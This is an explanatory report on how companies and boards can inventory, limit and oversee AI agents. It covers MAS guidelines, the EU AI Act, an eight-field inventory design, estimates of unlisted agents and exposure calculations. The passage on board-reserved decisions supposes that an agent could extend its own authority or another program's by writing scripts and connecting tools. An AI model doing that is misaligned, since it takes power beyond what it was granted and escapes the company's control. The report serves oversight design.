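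Under MAS guidelines, financial institutions remain accountable for the AI used in their services even if another company developed, operates or provides it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). A bank couldn't excuse a bad decision by an AI service embedded in software on the grounds that it had bought the software for something else.

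In its November 2025 draft, MAS already asked for an accurate and up-to-date inventory of AI use cases, systems and models, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. The inventory was to include AI from third parties, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

The guidelines take effect in two steps. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027. They should meet those on controls over a system's life cycle and on having enough skilled staff by 7 October 2028. The draft placed the inventory among the risk management systems, which belong to the first step.

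ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, supported MAS's aims but objected that the draft's scope was so broad that firms might have to put even low-impact internal tools through the full governance process. The objection is fair when applied to elaborate testing and approval, but less convincing for a short inventory entry, because somebody has to know that a tool exists and what it can do before classing it as low-impact. A tool's impact can also change. Google's office agents could only draft emails at first, but months later they could send them.

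Under the final guidelines, institutions should decide for themselves how to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. MAS had already described its approach as proportionate in its press statement on the draft, carried in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Firms can also use a toolkit written by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes the consortium's handbook for executives.

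MAS can consider how well an institution follows its guidelines when it assesses the institution's risk, although the guidelines aren't law and breaking them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. A bank in Singapore therefore has more reason to follow them than an American bank has to follow SR 26-2. MAS's approach is closer to that of the Australian supervisor APRA, which has warned that it may act against firms that manage AI poorly.

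Even so, MAS is still working out its guidance on agents. Tan reports that it will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Fintech News Singapore describes a separate framework, SAFR, for how firms authorise and record what agents do. Until there is more detail, each bank has to decide whether to list an agent that starts ten copies of itself as one entry or eleven.

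### What the EU's AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act binds companies in every industry, but it contains no general duty for them to list the AI they use. Most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. An agent that approves suppliers' invoices wouldn't normally qualify.

The Act separates providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. A company that uses a high-risk system must:

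- follow the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
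- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

Public bodies and some private companies, including those that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using an AI system. Fines for breaking the rules for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

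A company can hardly perform these duties without an inventory, though none of them explicitly requires one. For example, a recruitment system may begin to rank applicants after an update. If nobody has noticed the new feature, nobody is overseeing it, keeping its logs or telling applicants about it. The company would be breaking several rules, and not having known about the feature would be a poor defence.

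Staff can also move a company into the stricter category without meaning to. The Act treats a company as the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A personnel manager who sets up an office agent to rank applicants might do this in an afternoon. The company would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a formal assessment showing that the agent meets the Act's requirements.

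The Act does create one public list, an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register their systems there, and public authorities must register their use of them. A private company that only uses such a system doesn't have to register, so its board can't rely on the database to find out which systems the company runs.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and lending from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

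The Act doesn't mention agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. It excludes scripts that only follow rules written by people. The Act places duties on the company and gives the board no separate ones.

Two older EU laws come closer to requiring a list. The General Data Protection Regulation makes most sizeable organisations keep a record of how and why they use personal data, which should include any agent that handles customer records. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to document the business functions that rely on information technology and the software that supports those functions, and to keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. It also gives the management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. These rules apply whether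 or not the software contains AI, so a bank's forgotten matching script belongs in its records as much as an agent does.

### Voluntary frameworks

Companies outside finance mostly rely on voluntary standards. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It recommends that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems and give this work resources in line with their priorities (Govern 1.6). NIST's companion playbook suggests making a particular person or team responsible for the inventory and deciding which systems it will cover. The framework also recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It predates the wide use of agents and doesn't address them specifically, though its definition of an AI system allows for different levels of autonomy.

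ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how to set up a management system for AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets a company hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The standard requires a company to define which AI systems its management system covers, assess their risks and effects, and document the data, tools and other resources they depend on, but no single clause requires a company-wide inventory of AI. Top management has to set the policy, provide resources and review the results.

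The company chooses the certificate's scope, however, and can limit it to one product or department. A software firm could hold a valid certificate for the chatbot it sells while its finance department runs dozens of unlisted agents. Directors should therefore ask what a certificate covers.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's technology and media sectors, released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access and how freely it can act, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or other agent that supervises it. This addresses the problem with permission inheritance, where an agent's actions appear under a manager's name. The framework is voluntary and concentrates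 on deploying agents well, so it offers less help to companies trying to find agents their staff have already deployed.

The table compares these instruments. "Must" applies only to the binding ones, and the others recommend or expect.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What to list | The board's part | Are agents covered? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | Nothing specific | Try in good faith to set up reporting on central risks, and respond to warnings | Not by name; only where they create such a risk | Rulings of 1996, 2006 and 2019 |
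| SR 26-2 | Nobody; meant mainly for US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Models under development or in use, as "common industry practice" | None named | No | 17 April 2026 |
| MAS guidelines | No legal penalty, but MAS expects all financial institutions in Singapore to follow them | AI use cases, systems and models, including third parties' (in the draft) | Oversee AI risk with clear accountability; set risk appetite and policies | Yes; more guidance may follow a 2027 consultation | Issued 7 October 2026; effective October 2027 and October 2028 |
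| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI in the EU | No general list; providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems | None named | Yes, if they meet the definition of an AI system; most duties apply only to high-risk uses | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Business functions that rely on technology, supporting software, supplier contracts | Ultimate responsibility for technology risk | Yes, as software | 17 January 2025 |
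| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | AI systems, according to the organisation's priorities | Executives take responsibility for AI risk decisions | Not singled out | January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose to adopt it | AI systems within the chosen scope, and the resources they use | Top management sets policy and reviews results | Not singled out | December 2023 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | No general list; each agent should have its own identity | Leaders assign responsibility for agents | Yes, exclusively | January 2026 |

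## What an inventory and a board report would have to contain

The rules and standards described so far give little detail on what an inventory entry should contain, and even less on how directors could judge whether the inventory is any good. Published proposals supply parts of a design, but companies have tried only some of those parts.

Banks have the most experience, since most of those that Singapore's financial supervisor, MAS, reviewed in 2024 already kept an AI inventory. Under MAS's draft guidelines, an inventory would record each system's purpose, scope, dependencies, responsible people, model type, data, lifecycle stage, risk rating and whether anyone has validated it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. The inventory is one of 17 "considerations" in the industry handbook that MAS backed, and tracking changes is another,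 according to Linklaters. The handbook's companion volumes include case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. Parts of the handbook therefore reflect real practice, although firms have a reason to describe their own practice favourably.

For agents in particular, Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card", which they compare to a nutrition label. The card lists the agent's owner and developer, what the agent can do, which tools and other agents it interacts with, how autonomous it is, and what evidence there is that it has no more access than it needs. They built a prototype card for a security monitoring agent but report no trial in a company.

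Guides for directors are further from practice. Evans and colleagues' role descriptions and authority matrices for agents are legal advice. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (INFORMS, 2026) is an opinion column by Dave Chatterjee, and *From systems of record to systems of trust* is a personal view by Sharma on the World Economic Forum's website. Neither opinion piece offers data, but both contain ideas a company could test cheaply.

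Most of these proposals describe the software. A board also needs to know what authority the company has delegated to it. When companies delegate authority to people, they have long recorded the power granted, who received it and when it ends. The design below combines both kinds of information.

### Eight fields

The table shows an entry for the purchasing manager's approval agent from the first section.

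| Field | Example entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision held | Approves suppliers' invoices that match a purchase order | Two agents with the same product and access may have very different powers |
| Limit | £10,000 per invoice and £60,000 per day; no invoices with new bank details | Access rights seldom include an amount or a purpose |
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Somebody has to explain mistakes and decide whether the agent should continue |
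| Granted by | Finance director, 1 October 2026 | Shows whether anyone entitled to delegate the decision did so |
| Access held and used | Held: everything the manager's login can do, including changing suppliers' details. Used: orders, email, approvals | The difference is access that the company can probably remove |
| Connected systems | Accounting package, mailbox, model provider; the payment job acts on its approvals | Shows what a mistake or a theft could reach |
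| How to stop it | Disable it in the vendor's console, then suspend the payment job; tested in November, 25 minutes | Staff shouldn't have to work this out during an incident |
| Expiry date | 30 September 2027 | Makes somebody decide whether the company still needs it |

The owner and the person who granted the authority should usually be different people. Grantors can't pass on more authority than they have, so a manager who may approve £10,000 can't authorise an agent to approve £25,000. Neither Mondaq nor Elsayed and Jones include the grantor in their lists of fields. This field will often be blank for software that staff built themselves, and the company can use the blanks to find unrecorded authority and approve or withdraw it.

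To fill in the access field, an administrator compares the agent's permissions with several months of logs. The administrator should ask the owner before removing an unused permission, since a year-end job may need it only in December. The agent needs its own account before this comparison can work, because if it shares a login with a manager, the log mixes their actions.

The inventory would have to record indirect connections as well as direct ones. One governance specialist told Elsayed and Jones about wanting to see what an application could do directly, and then its second- and third-degree connections. For example, the approval agent can't pay anyone, but the payment job pays whatever the agent approves.

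Software that moves money, decides about people or does something hard to undo needs all eight fields in its inventory entry. A script that formats a sales report needs only its decision ("none"), an owner, a way to stop it and an expiry date. Filling in eight fields for every script would be a lot of work. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase argues against a uniform set of controls for all agentic systems because their autonomy, access and impact differ so much, which is also a good argument for keeping simple scripts' entries short.

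The more serious objection is that lists go stale, and an annual questionnaire couldn't keep up with an organisation like the one Parisel studied. But software can refresh some fields, such as access and connections, every night, and Elsayed and Jones want governance platforms to do this. People then have to maintain only the fields that no scan can fill, which change less often: the decision, the limit, the owner and the grantor.

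Expiry dates help with the rest if the company acts when they pass. For a minor script, the company can disable the credential and see whether anyone complains. It can't do that with a critical system such as payroll, so an expired entry for one should go to the owner's superior. Owners may also renew everything without looking, as managers do in access reviews. Asking owners to state how many decisions the software made last month would at least force them to look at it.

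### Recording delegations instead of agents

A company can't list every running copy of its agents in an inventory, because an agent may start, approve an invoice and disappear within a minute. Canale and Soulis point out that a periodic scan misses such an agent unless it is running at the time of the scan. A count of running copies would also mean little.

The inventory can list each delegation of authority. One line might read "approve matched invoices up to £10,000 for the northern business unit", which would cover the unit's agent and all ten copies it starts at the end of the month. The line has to change only when the decision, the limit or the people responsible change. This format also matches the schedule of signing limits that directors already know.

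Singapore's proposed SAFR framework goes further and checks individual actions. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, which blocks each action until the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that each action leaves one structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. This approach would work even for an agent that exists for four seconds, but the checkpoint needs a record of what the agent may do, which a list of delegations could supply.

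SAFR is a proposal, and MAS has not made it a supervisory expectation. Outside agents pose a related problem, for example when a customer's agent asks a bank to move money. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS will develop a protocol to help financial institutions establish such an agent's identity, authority and mandate, which are close to the fields of a delegation.

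Even a complete list of delegations would omit the forgotten address script, because nobody delegated anything to it. The script also wouldn't have to pass a checkpoint, because its working key gives it direct access to the database.

The best inventory probably has one line per delegation, with the configured agents, automations and machine identities that use it listed underneath. An administrator can then look for machine identities that belong to no line. Each one is either an orphaned account or was left off the list. This check, too, will miss agents that use employees' logins, which is another reason to give them their own accounts.

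### Estimating how many are missing

A list of 165 agents and automations doesn't show how many others there are. A company can estimate that number by having two teams search with different methods, without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team uses accounts and device scans and finds 120, and the other interviews departments and reads contracts and bills and finds 90. If 45 items appear on both lists, the teams have found 165 different items in total.

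Of the 90 items that the second team found, the first team had also found 45, or half. If the first team found half of everything, its 120 items are half of the total, so the company has about 240. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (120 × 90) / 45 = 240

Together the teams found 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different items, so about 75 of the estimated 240, or 31%, are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

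A standard calculation that accounts only for chance gives a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 275 for the total, so 35 to 110 could still be missing.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that an item found by one search is no more likely than other items to turn up in the second. But software that is hard to find by one method tends to be hard to find by others. Both the scan and the interviews will miss a script that runs under an employee's login, has no budget and belongs to nobody in particular.

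Suppose the company really has 300 items, of which 150 are easy to find and 150 are hard:

| | Easy items found | Hard items found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 70%, or 105 | 10%, or 15 | 120 |
| Second search | 50%, or 75 | 10%, or 15 | 90 |
| Both, on average | 35%, or 52.5 | 1%, or 1.5 | 54 |

The searches again find 120 and 90 items, but now 54 appear in both, because both searches concentrate on the half that is easy to find. The formula gives 120 × 90 / 54 = 200, which is a third too low. The company would believe that 44 items were missing when the real number was 144. Software that neither search could ever find doesn't affect the calculation, so the board should treat the estimate of missing items as a minimum.

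The estimate can also be too high. *Portal Walkthrough*, an unofficial guide to managing Microsoft's agents, recommends exporting two of Microsoft's lists and investigating any agent that appears on only one. That is a sensible check, but the overlap between the lists shouldn't go into the formula. The lists come from different products and probably cover partly different kinds of agents, so a small overlap may only reflect that difference.

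Poor matching has the same effect. If nine of the 45 shared items have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 36 and the estimate rises to 300. Both teams should record an identifier that stays the same when a name changes, such as an account number. They should also search at about the same time, so that little of the software changes between the two searches.

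### Hiding some to see who finds them

A company can also test a search directly. An auditor plants 20 dummy automations that only write the time to a test file, and doesn't tell the people who maintain the inventory. If their next search finds 13, it has found 65% of them.

With only 20 dummies, the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 85%. If the search also found 120 real items, the company might have about 185 in total, but anything from 140 to 290 would be consistent with the test. Planting 100 dummies and finding 65 would narrow the interval to about 55% to 74%, but would take five times the work.

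It may be more useful to see which dummies the search missed. Suppose the auditor planted four of each kind:

| Kind of dummy | Found, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Script with its own service account | 4 |
| Agent built in the office suite | 4 |
| Scheduled job on a server | 3 |
| Script on a laptop | 2 |
| Agent using an employee's login | 0 |

This company should look at employees' logins next. The search found none of the four agents, but that result is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 60%, so it doesn't show that the search never finds such agents.

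The result applies to real software only as far as the dummies resemble it. Auditors can plant only the kinds of automation they have thought of. Dummies also have no users who might mention them in an interview and no bills that might reveal them, so they could be harder to find than real automations. The closest published test is Canale and Soulis's trial with artificial agents, but it measured a detector on one laptop rather than a company's whole search.

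The dummies shouldn't have access to real data, and someone in the security team should know about them in case they set off an alarm. The auditor also has to remove all 20 afterwards so they don't become orphaned accounts.

### What to do with what turns up

Employees who expect the company to shut down whatever it finds have a reason to hide it. The best evidence on what happens after discovery comes from Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, the study of 27 unapproved systems that Canale and Soulis cite. The systems included a spreadsheet for calculating freight costs, a bank's currency trading tool and a simulator of natural disasters. Their fates varied:

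| What the company did | Systems |
|---|---|
| Replaced it with another system | 11 |
| Let the business unit keep running it | 8 |
| Moved it to the IT department | 4 |
| Phased it out without a replacement | 4 |

Companies kept 12 of the 27 systems and replaced another 11, so software continued to do the job in 23 cases. The systems they dropped or replaced usually had technical faults as well as problems with people, such as dependence on a single developer. Widely used systems tended to survive. A company can register software without taking it away from the department that controls it. In one bank, the marketing department kept control of its customer database after the bank added it to the official list of applications.

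How the company treated the builder could matter too. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database without permission. The database was unreliable and the firm replaced it, but the firm involved the employee in building the new one and so kept that person's knowledge.

Another company can't expect the same rates, because Fürstenau and colleagues relied on 35 interviews, mostly with one person per system, and could include only systems that people were willing to discuss. The interviews also took place long before companies used AI agents. An agent that approves payments may need to be stopped at once, whereas a decision about a spreadsheet could wait for a committee.

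The study suggests recording an outcome for each agent or automation that a search finds, and setting a deadline for somebody to choose that outcome. Otherwise the search only makes the list longer.

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents before a company can see them pushes their use into less visible channels. Their detector shows the user a notice about the company's policy and records the user's acknowledgement, without blocking anything. They also cite a model of staff bringing their own AI to work, in which prohibition left about as much risk as the baseline measures did. Their argument is plausible, and Okta's survey found that many workers who used unapproved tools thought approval took too long. But the model is theoretical, and Canale and Soulis tested whether their detector finds agents, not whether the notice changes what people do.

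A company can give employees less reason to hide their agents and automations by making registration quick and promising not to punish anyone who reports their own tools. It can then be strict about the few tools that matter. An employee who registers an agent for summarising meetings should get an answer the same day, but an agent that changes suppliers' bank details should lose its access until somebody has reviewed it, even if its builder cooperated.

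### Why a limit per action misleads

Companies control employees' spending mainly by limiting each transaction. This works partly because people are slow. An employee who approves refunds of up to £500 might handle a few dozen a day and would probably notice if they all went to the same bank account. An agent with the same limit can approve hundreds before anybody checks them.

A better measure of the possible loss is

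exposure = value per action × actions per hour × hours until noticed

If an agent can refund £500 at a time, makes 120 refunds an hour and could go wrong for six hours before anyone noticed, its exposure is £500 × 120 × 6 = £360,000. By comparison, a program that can make one payment of £50,000, which the treasurer checks the same day, has an exposure of £50,000.

| Software | Limit per action | Actions before someone notices | Exposure |
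|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | £500 | 720 | £360,000 |
| Large payment | £50,000 | 1 | £50,000 |
| Refund agent, if someone notices within half an hour | £500 | 60 | £30,000 |
| Refund agent, with a daily cap of £20,000 | £500 | 40 | £20,000 |

A signing schedule would rank the large payment first because its limit is 100 times higher, but the refund agent could lose about seven times as much. The last two rows show that the company can reduce this potential loss by checking more often or capping the daily total, without inconveniencing customers by lowering the £500 limit.

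The exposure also depends on how long it takes to stop the agent. If staff notice the problem after six hours but need another 40 minutes to shut the agent down, the exposure rises from £360,000 to £400,000.

The formula gives a worst case by assuming that every refund is wrong and as large as possible, and that the company recovers none of the money. Its least reliable input is the time until someone notices the error. Managers will tend to guess too low, so it is better to look up how long past mistakes took to find. Slow errors can be expensive too. A script that overpays a supplier by £200 a day costs £146,000 over two years without ever doing anything that looks unusual.

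Separate agents may also fail at the same time. INFORMS describes teams that deploy agents without knowing the company's cumulative exposure. If three business units run the refund agent with the same instructions, one bad change to those instructions could cost £1.08 million before anyone notices.

Some harm doesn't fit the formula. An agent that wrongly refuses 30 loan applications an hour for eight hours affects 240 people, and a board should see that number, not a conversion into pounds. Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that bargains so hard that a critical supplier collapses. Each contract could be within its limit and the agent would be doing what it was told, so the company would have to question the goal it gave the agent.

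### Whether access controls do more than lists

A daily cap in the refund system applies to every program that issues refunds, including any that nobody has listed. A trading limit could have stopped Knight Capital's router, which an inventory entry alone could not have done. A security manager with a small budget could reasonably conclude that access controls should come before an inventory.

A company shouldn't wait for a complete inventory before it limits software that can move money. Caps on how much the software can move, separate accounts for agents and the removal of unused permissions all reduce the damage from software the company doesn't know about.

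But whoever sets the cap needs to know which agents use the refund system and what for. If the busiest legitimate agent refunds £15,000 on an ordinary day, a £10,000 cap will regularly stop it, and staff will soon ask for an exemption. Access controls also can't distinguish a recruiter reading applicants' files from an agent using the same login to rank them. And when a control stops something at night, the person on duty needs to know whom to call.

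### What the board decides

A board can't usefully review 165 entries, and if it tried, it would have less time for the questions that only directors can settle. One is which decisions the company will never delegate to software. The INFORMS column recommends sorting actions by how serious they are and how easily the company can reverse them, and leaves it to senior leaders to say which always need a human. For an ordinary trading company, the board might reserve:

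- dismissing or disciplining an employee
- accepting new bank details for a supplier
- any payment above £250,000
- giving software new authority, raising its limits or turning off its monitoring

The last item matters because agents can write scripts and connect tools. Without it, an agent could extend its own authority, or another program's, while staying within the rules.

The list of decisions reserved for people has to be short enough for them to handle. Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if reviewers get far more cases than they can check. A board that adds a decision to the list should ask how many cases it will involve and who has time to decide them.

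The board also decides who may grant everything else. It could let managers delegate decisions within their own limits, require the finance director's agreement above a certain exposure, and make every grant expire within a year. With a threshold based on exposure instead of the limit per action, the £500 refund agent would need the finance director's agreement, as it should. If an agent passes work to another agent, the second agent needs a grant too.

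Management is responsible for the rest: searching for software, keeping the list, choosing the tools, setting individual limits, naming owners, fixing problems found in the searches and practising shutdowns. Sharma's rule that a named executive must own the consequences of an agent's actions is sound here, because a director who attends several meetings a year can't supervise an agent. The board should be able to see whether managers are doing this work.

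### A report on one page

No company appears to have published a board report of this kind, so the layout below is a proposal. The figures are invented but follow from the examples above.

| | This quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Listed agents and automations | 165 | 130 |
| – can move money or commit the company | 12 | 11 |
| – decide about customers, applicants or staff | 28 | 19 |
| – change records | 45 | 38 |
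| – only read, draft or recommend | 80 | 62 |
| Estimated share missing from the list | At least 31% | At least 45% |
| Listed items without an owner | 33 (20%) | 39 (30%) |
| Largest exposure | £400,000 (refund agent) | £400,000 (refund agent) |
| Longest time to stop, as tested | 3 hours 10 minutes | Not tested |

The list grew by 35 in three months, mostly because the company found software that already existed. The estimated missing share fell, and if that estimate is right, the total hardly changed, from about 236 last quarter to 240 now. A director who saw only the first line might be alarmed by the growth, but the largest exposure is more worrying. It hasn't changed, so a director should ask why nobody has capped the refund agent.

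The 80 items that only make recommendations are also worth checking occasionally. If staff approve nearly everything one of them suggests, that item may belong two or three lines higher.

The time it takes to stop an agent has to be measured in a drill. The INFORMS column suggests simulating a misbehaving agent and measuring how long it takes to stop it, rather than whether anyone can. A useful drill starts without warning, preferably in the evening, and covers the agent with the largest exposure and a few others picked at random. Timing continues until the last copy of the agent and any jobs that depend on it have stopped. Drills tend to reveal ordinary problems, such as an owner on holiday or a login that staff can't disable without also locking out a manager.

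Managers can improve several of these numbers without improving anything else. They can cut the share without an owner to zero by entering the chief information officer as the owner of all 33. They can reduce the estimated missing share by running two searches that look in the same places, because the formula gives a smaller total when the results overlap more. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since a team short of time will naturally choose the easiest second search.

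### Independent checking

Somebody who doesn't maintain the inventory should therefore choose the search methods, plant the dummies and time the drills. In a large company, internal audit could do this. An outside firm could too, preferably one that doesn't sell the scanner. To check owners, an auditor can phone ten of them and ask what their software does and how they would stop it.

An auditor can also work backwards from results by picking 60 recent payments at random from the ledger and finding out who or what decided on each one. If unlisted software decided any of them, the auditor has found a gap in the list without a scan. If people or listed software decided all 60, the auditor can be about 95% confident that unlisted software decides fewer than 5% of payments. The same method works for refunds, rejected job applications and closed accounts.

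This test finds software by how much it decides, which is closer to what a board cares about than a count of scripts. But it will miss programs that rarely act, including old code like Knight's that stays dormant until it fails. It also depends on how carefully the auditor traces each decision, since the ledger may list a manager when the decision was made by an agent using that manager's login.

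For a single important decision, Sharma proposes a harder version called a "synthetic subpoena", in which management has to defend an agent's action as though a court had asked, and trace it back to a defined objective and a human intention. Sharma thinks a system that fails shouldn't be operating. That is too strict for a script that sorts emails, but reasonable for an agent that refuses loans. A small company without auditors could do much of this in an afternoon by picking 20 payments and asking the bookkeeper who approved them.
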